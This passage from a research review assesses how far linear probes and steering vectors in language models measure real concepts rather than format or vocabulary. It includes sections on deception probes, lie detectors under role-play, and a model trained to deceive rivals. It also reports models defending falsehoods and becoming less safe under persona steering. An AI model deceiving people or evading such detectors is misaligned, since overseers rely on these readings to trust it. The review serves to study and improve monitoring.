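The study takes the second column as a sign that a probe can learn the real concept once format no longer predicts the label. The evidence for this is weaker, because the test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts. A probe could pass by learning that benchmark questions and dialogue openings get one label and user requests get the other. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to show that it belongs to a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers wrote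 those prompts to test models. A better test would hold out one entire source of evaluation prompts and one of user requests.

### When the control removes the answer

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tried to remove the effects of format from a model's activations. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to predict the activations from each question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the predictions. A new probe on what remained was right 33.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

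They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format. But each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracts any effect of the reasoning. Write an activation as

h = (average for its type of reasoning) + (individual variation)

The average h for a type of reasoning is also the average h for its benchmark, so predicting h from the benchmark recovers that average. Subtracting the prediction leaves only individual variation. All three types then have the same average, and a linear probe has almost nothing to separate them by. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented reasoning types perfectly.

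The original 100% is just as hard to interpret. When every label has its own source, neither the high score nor the fall shows whether the probe detects the concept or the source. Sahoo and colleagues have some independent evidence for their view, since steering from one type of reasoning towards another did not do significantly better than steering along 20 random directions. They would need questions of all three types written in the same format to settle the matter.

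### Rewording true and false statements

A probe can fail on new wording because the direction that separated the old texts doesn't separate the new ones, or because no direction does. Most tests train a probe on ordinary texts and try it on altered ones, so a failure could have either cause. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained and tested new probes on the altered texts.

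They started with true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda, translated the statements into French or Spanish, or negated them. To measure how unusual the result was for a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, so higher values mean more surprising text.

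On simple factual statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUROC also fell on three harder datasets and in other model families, though by widely varying amounts. The decline was steepest in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to pretraining text.

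Translating the statements did not measurably raise perplexity, but it lowered the non-linear probe's AUROC more than their perplexity would predict. Negating the statements had no effect on that probe. Truth probes trained on ordinary statements have often failed on negated ones. This result suggests that the problem was the directions those probes learned, because true and false negated statements were still separable.

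Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true. On the simple statements, its answers got worse faster than the probes did as the text became stranger. So the loss is not specific to probes, and some of it is to be expected if heavy typos make a statement hard to understand. They did not test natural paraphrases, because generating many unusual ones without changing the meaning is difficult. The study is good evidence that odd text weakens the truth signal, but more limited evidence of how ordinary rewording affects it.

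### What contributes to a probe's score

Another approach is to trace a probe's score back through the model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for probes of sentiment, toxicity, reasoning and truth, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates that part using a sparse set of features, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score.

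The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones. It seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. Such a feature adds roughly the same amount c to the score of every review:

score = w·x + b = (contribution of opinion) + c + b

Among reviews, the constant b can cancel c, so the feature doesn't affect how well the probe separates good reviews from bad ones. But another kind of text, such as a news report, may lack c, and its score would then shift even if it was just as positive. A cut-off chosen on reviews could misclassify the text.

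Another sentiment feature responded to superlatives and other strong words of praise, even when they appeared in proper names. Palit and colleagues note that the listed features recover only part of the probe's direction, probably because the opinion in a film review often depends on negation and metaphor across a whole sentence. The trace therefore shows that the probe partly measures domain and vocabulary, but it may measure other things too.

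The toxicity probe relied more clearly on particular words. Most of its signal came from two features in the first layer, where the model has had little chance to use context. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Removing the features that contributed to the probe but not to the next token lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3, so the traced features do affect the score. Toxicity often lies in the words themselves, so a probe like this can be accurate on most text, but it may still give a high score to a report that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

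The reasoning probe picked up a question format. One of its features responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". That feature was present for 71 of the prompts that required several steps of reasoning and for none that required only recall.

### Vocabulary at every depth

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether later layers discard vocabulary and keep only the meaning. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For example, the original could be "the cat chased the dog", the paraphrase "the dog was chased by the cat" and the distractor "the dog chased the cat". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random,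 it would pass a third of the time.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, errors were less common in later layers but did not disappear. Two models trained to measure similarity in meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity. They did poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to recover each token from its activation. This was easy in the early layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again in later layers. Results on the sentence test were also poor in the middle layers, so those layers had not replaced information about wording with information about meaning. This matters because researchers often read evaluative directions from middle layers.

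The sentence test measures distance across the whole activation, but a probe uses only one direction, which vocabulary may barely affect. The results show that a probe could use vocabulary as a shortcut at every depth. Whether a given probe does so depends on its training data.

### Training on varied styles

If narrow training data is the cause, more varied data should help. Kumar tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), using probes for deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but it fell sharply when Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways. Kumar then trained new probes on text in several styles. Their average AUROC was 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training.

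The test styles were new, so the probes can't have succeeded by memorising them. The activations must have contained a signal of deception common to the different styles, and the first probes missed it because their training examples could be classified without it. Kumar attributes the failure to narrow training data rather than to any limit on what probes can do. Larger models had seemed to give more fragile probes, but training on varied styles worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so Kumar attributes that pattern to the data as well.

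In the same study, probes trained on one domain of deception still failed on others, which Kumar attributes to a difference in geometry between the domains rather than a poor choice of layer. Training on varied styles therefore helps probes generalise across styles but not across domains. Probes limited to a single dimension also reached only 0.61 to 0.80 AUROC, while those that used five or more recovered the signal, so a reading based on one simple contrast may miss much of it.

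*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports the view that a transferable signal exists alongside the superficial one. The study split activations into principal components and used a language model to judge whether each component looked like deception in general, based on the texts at its two ends. Training a probe on only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using an ideal choice of components on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The components that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data.

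*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions given to the model when a deception probe is trained explain 70% of the probe's performance. This agrees with Noël's finding that a direction depends heavily on its contrast prompts. Building probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios.

### Transfer between English and Chinese

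English and Chinese share almost no written words, so a probe that only recognised English words should fail on Chinese text. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, tested this in Llama-3.1 with the virtues and vices of five moral foundations. Both sentences in each pair began with the same neutral context, such as an animal shelter, but one ended with a virtuous action and the other with a vicious one. The researchers trained a separate probe for each virtue and vice in each language, then tested it in the other.

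To compare the two directions of transfer, they calculated

δ = (accuracy from English to Chinese) − (accuracy from Chinese to English)

The results varied with the concept:

| Concept | Transfer | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of sanctity | Good both ways | Near 0 |
| Care | Better from Chinese to English | −0.28 |
| Disloyalty | Better from Chinese to English | −0.29 |
| Respect for sanctity | Better from English to Chinese | 0.30 |
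| Respect for authority | Better from English to Chinese | 0.22 |
| Unfairness, loyalty, defiance of authority | Poor both ways | Near 0 |

The successful transfers are evidence that the probes don't rely only on particular strings of letters. They are weaker evidence that the probes detect more than single-word concepts. Hu and colleagues built the endings around keywords from English and Chinese moral dictionaries, and a multilingual model may represent "compassion" and its Chinese translation with similar vectors. A probe that detects compassion words in any language would then transfer well without detecting who did what.

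Hu and colleagues attribute the one-way transfers to culture, suggesting, for example, that the Chinese idea of care is broader than the English one and includes it. A simpler possible explanation is the probe's cut-off, which affects accuracy. If Chinese activations generally lie further along a direction than English ones, a cut-off set on English sentences could put nearly every Chinese sentence on the same side, even if the direction ranks them correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so reporting it for each transfer would distinguish the two explanations.

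### Controls for vocabulary and format

The most direct way to control vocabulary is to keep nearly every word the same. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements about groups of people with their negations, which differ only by a word such as "not". A probe might still respond to the presence of an extra word, so as a control they replaced the negation with the meaningless string "ttt". Among 16 models, those that had been consistent in how they treated harmful and safe statements scored worse with the meaningless string, so their scores had depended on the meaning of the negation. The other models did not score worse, which suggests that their scores had not depended on the negation.

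Matching the format is harder, because the property has to appear somewhere in the text. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, put it in an earlier sentence. In each message, the sender shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The two messages in each pair ended identically, and only the sentence before the ending revealed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth.

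In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts scored 48% on the same held-out phrasings, which is about chance. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the label, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6. Kwon takes the gradual rise in the version without this leak as a sign that the model computes the sender's intent. That inference is risky if it rests on the rise alone. The probe for reasoning types also rose from near chance to 100% with depth, even though each type had its own benchmark and the probe could have relied on differences in format.

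The held-out phrasings and a version in which both kinds of message contained an explicit request are stronger evidence. A probe that only detects requests could not distinguish the two kinds of message in that version. In four models, the probe scored 0.90 to 1.00 on it, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

Kwon also tested whether the probe was just detecting warmth, a natural confound for evaluative probes. In this test, the sender's wish had to be inferred from the context. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones was right 63–83% of the time, depending on the model. Warmth therefore doesn't explain all of the probe's accuracy, but the drop from near-perfect suggests that the direction depends partly on the emotional setting.

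Word counts are a weak text-only baseline when the test uses new phrasings, because they treat "blunt" and "frank" as unrelated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore tries four baselines on the same data splits as its probes for unsafe prompts: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and length alone. It compares the probes with the best of these baselines. For probes that detect who wrote a text, *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a baseline that averages the tokens' vectors from the embedding matrix. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors there, so this baseline can match synonyms, but it cannot use word order or context.

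When a probe and a text-only baseline score about the same on a dataset, that dataset can't show whether the probe relies only on word statistics. Wang and colleagues found nearly equal scores on malicious prompts, where a simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually scored above 95%. Testing both on new data can reveal a difference. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the activation probe on separate evaluation datasets. The activations therefore added information that word statistics did not capture, although a baseline that recognises synonyms might have narrowed the gap.

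## Where readings and behaviour come apart

A probe that passes every control for vocabulary and format can still mislead in a new situation. Most of these controls use short, self-contained prompts, but in a long conversation the model may take on a role in which the same direction gives the opposite reading.

### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a direction for factuality as conversations went on, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No". A logistic regression on the activations at the answer token learned to separate the factual answers from the others. If φ is the regression's score, the margin over a set of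 questions is

margin = Σᵢ [φ(question i, factual answer) − φ(question i, non-factual answer)]

A negative margin means that the direction ranks the false answers as more factual.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. The margin on new science questions then became negative, and a direction for ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the regression had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new regression on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and labelled the answers in both by whether they were factually true.

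The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Margins became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The readings therefore still matched the model's behaviour, even where that behaviour no longer matched the facts.

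Lampinen and colleagues replayed these conversations from scripts that Gemma had not written, but a consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3-14B reversed in the opposite-day test, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance from the start, so there was no baseline for the longer tests.

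The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues built a second direction from the token just before the answer. Steering along it made the model say "yes" more often in an empty context, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation, it still made the model say "yes" more often.

The study covers only a few conversations. Its main readings come after the answer, so they don't show that the direction caused the answer. The chakra conversation is better evidence than the consciousness questions, which have debatable answers, because its questions are less ambiguous.

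### Has the direction failed?

Whether a reversal counts as a failure depends on what the direction is meant to measure. A preference direction should change when the character's preferences do, as Gilg and colleagues' preference vector did under the evil persona. A character's beliefs can also change while the facts stay the same, so a lie detector that follows those beliefs will not flag a false claim the character sincerely believes, such as that the earth is flat.

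Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role and has not changed its underlying beliefs. The scripted argument supports this explanation, since a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message.

Other experiments suggest that a model can play a role without much change in its truth readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, with false statements on the same topics the persona would have rejected. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play the personas, the believed statements scored slightly higher than the rejected ones for all 15 personas, but still scored as false.

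For trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They then challenged each model on false statements it had apparently just made:

| Training | Rise in truth score of false statements | False statements defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the persona's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
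| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The score in the last row is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whose scores rose the most. Models that behave similarly can have quite different readings. The last two models defended falsehoods about equally often, although the truth scores had moved more than twice as far in one as in the other.

The probe's training data may explain why some truth readings follow the character and others don't. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each question had a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from the character. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then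 placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also ran a compliance test, in which the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. These are the AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
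| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| New probe: similar statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes ranked the character's falsehoods above the truth once the prompt no longer revealed the label. All four earlier probes scored far below chance on the compliance test, which suggests that they partly measure whether an answer follows instructions. The new probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because its training data included instructions to give the wrong answer. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more impressive, because its training data included none.

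Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows with a simple game why this happens. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies can't tell which of the two it measures. With a rival they are always opposite, which gives

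AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, the probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first score alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only read a copy of the truth value from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model uses this information.

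Lampinen and colleagues trained their direction on opposite-day prompts, which separate the truth from the expected answer, so confusion between the two doesn't fully explain the reversals they found. But a speaker on opposite day knows the answers are wrong, while the character in the chakra conversation seems to give its answers sincerely. The direction may separate sincere answers from insincere ones, which would also fit the weak effect of stories. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues worked on apparently sincere characters, but only in single-turn conversations. Running it on the chakra conversation would show whether the facts can still be read there.

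### Sounding generous and being generous

When Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards altruism, it gave away more money. A judge model also rated how altruistic each response was, and the ratings and the money did not always rise in proportion. In one game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. At the strongest steering, the altruism rating tripled but the payment rose by only half.

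Steering a model with a forgiveness vector sometimes moved its choices and the ratings of how forgiving it sounded in opposite directions. In one game, the model decides how much money to send to a player who has betrayed it before. Stronger steering made its responses sound more forgiving, but it sent less. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider what it might gain.

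Steering towards and away from altruism had asymmetric effects. Steering away made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but at more negative values its offers rose again in two games.

These results are hard to explain with a single axis, because steering changes the reading in proportion to β. If this reading determined how generous the model sounds and how much it gives, and both rose with it, then both would always rise with β. Ratings couldn't rise while payments fell, and offers couldn't increase at both ends of the scale. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

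A simpler explanation for some of the asymmetry is that the model may already be near the selfish end, with little room to be pushed further. Its readings were about the same without any instruction as under instructions to be selfish. This lack of room would explain a weak effect but not the rise in offers. The rise occurred at strengths where responses were becoming less coherent, so it may be a sign of damage.

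The forgiveness results are stronger evidence because Sun and Zhang kept the steering weak enough there for responses to stay coherent. But their description of forgiveness mentions restoring trust, and a small first payment is a reasonable way to do that. The vector may therefore represent forgiveness quite well, though not in the sense of sending more money.

A second vector, for expecting altruism from others, had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what another player would give. "I am generous" and "people are generous" therefore seem to have partly separate directions, so a high reading on one need not mean a high reading on the other.

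### Prompted and steered personas

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues also compared two ways of giving a model the same personality, prompting and steering. For 24 Big Five personas, they measured how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful requests.

In Llama-3.1-8B, prompted and steered activations had cosine similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20 in the layers that matter most for safety. Activations from prompts with and without example dialogues had similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, partly because both prompts contained the same description of the persona. Similar activations did not guarantee similar behaviour, since adding the harmless example dialogues lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 17% to 6%.

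Llama was much less safe when steered toward a persona than when prompted to adopt it, while the Gemma and Qwen models were less safe when prompted. In Llama, a cooperative and rule-following persona was among the safest when prompted but the least safe when steered. The difference remained after Li and colleagues chose a steering strength that expressed the personas about as strongly as the prompts did. They attribute it partly to the fact that Llama's direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction associated with refusing.

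The rank correlation between the personas' order under prompting and under steering was −0.37 in Llama, just short of statistical significance, and +0.24 in Gemma, also not significant. The paper's description of the order in Llama as inverted is therefore a little too strong, but the correlations do support its main conclusion that safety tests with prompts can't predict which personas will be dangerous under steering. By contrast, the prompted rankings agreed well between models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96.

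A persona vector built from prompted responses can correctly detect a prompted persona, but adding the vector to the activations may not produce the same internal state or behaviour as the prompt does.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest alternative to a projection is to ask the model about its state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the two methods in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn in 100 conversations, they asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They applied the matching probe to the response before the question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

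The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier readings. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Where the two had a significant positive relationship, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, while the later reading explained 13.6%.

Asking about feelings changed the reading, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position before an ordinary reply. Asking about the length of the last response changed it just as much. Asking a question therefore disturbs what the researcher wants to measure, even when the question isn't about feelings.

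Steering along a probe usually changed the matching rating in the expected direction, so the ratings had some meaning. But they weren't specific, since the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings of the model's own state also had almost as much in common with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did no better at matching the right probe.

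This disagreement doesn't prove that the probes were right and the ratings wrong. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes by steering and by instructing the models to sound happy or sad, so the probes may measure the mood of the text rather than a separate inner state. The later reading may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Still, a rating that doesn't match the mood of the model's previous response is a poor measure of that mood.

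### Questionnaires and behaviour

Personality questionnaires cover broader tendencies, and they predict behaviour poorly too. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' stated traits related to their behaviour as expected in only 45–62% of cases, depending on the trait. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the self-reports of 25 models often failed to predict how the models ranked in practice, even though the researchers had derived the test scenarios from the questionnaire statements.

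Personality questionnaires may predict models' behaviour poorly because their questions are too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and a set of questions about the task ahead, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. On tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Answers to the task-specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40, about as high as in studies of people.

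But the model could see its earlier answers in that experiment and may have matched its behaviour to them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link collapsed for sycophancy but remained for honesty.

### A more stable Big Five score

If questionnaire answers are unreliable, activations might give a better score. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed a method that places the model's neutral behaviour between two extremes. They prompt the model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, and to respond neutrally. A judge model rates the two extreme sets of responses from 0 to 100, which gives average ratings s₊ and s₋. Let p be the persona vector from the avoiding responses to the strong ones, and n the matching vector from the avoiding responses to the neutral ones. Then

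c = (n·p)/(p·p) and score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

with c limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the extremes score 10 and 90 and c is 0.4, the trait score is 42.

Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts and did the same for two standard questionnaires and for a judge's ratings of free responses. These are some of the averages, with standard deviations across the prompt sets:

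| Method | Extraversion, Qwen-2.5-7B | Conscientiousness, Llama-3-8B | Neuroticism, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Judged free responses | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 86.6 ± 0.5 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation scores had the smallest spread for every trait and model. They also stayed stable when the researchers reworded the instructions for the two extremes, which is encouraging because contrast prompts can matter a lot.

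The gap between the methods' scores is far larger than the spread within each method. For Llama's conscientiousness, the activation score and the judged score are 11 points apart, more than five times the larger of their standard deviations. Both scores are stable, so if they are supposed to measure the same thing, at least one must be wrong.

Some of the score's stability may also come from how it is built. Prompts that demand extreme behaviour probably get similar ratings however they are worded, which would keep s₊ and s₋ steady. Also, c measures only position along the line between the extremes. If p = (10, 0), neutral averages of n = (4, 0) and n = (4, 8) both give c = 0.4, although the second is 8 units off the line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line, and they claim that the score varies less between prompts, not that its absolute value is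 correct. Their mathematical argument for the method doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that trait scores change roughly linearly with small changes in the activations.

A score must be stable to be useful, but stability doesn't make it valid. For example, a method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, persona prompts made models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not bring the models' behaviour into line with those reports. To show that the activation score is valid, researchers would need to test whether it predicts what models do in tasks that were not used to build it.
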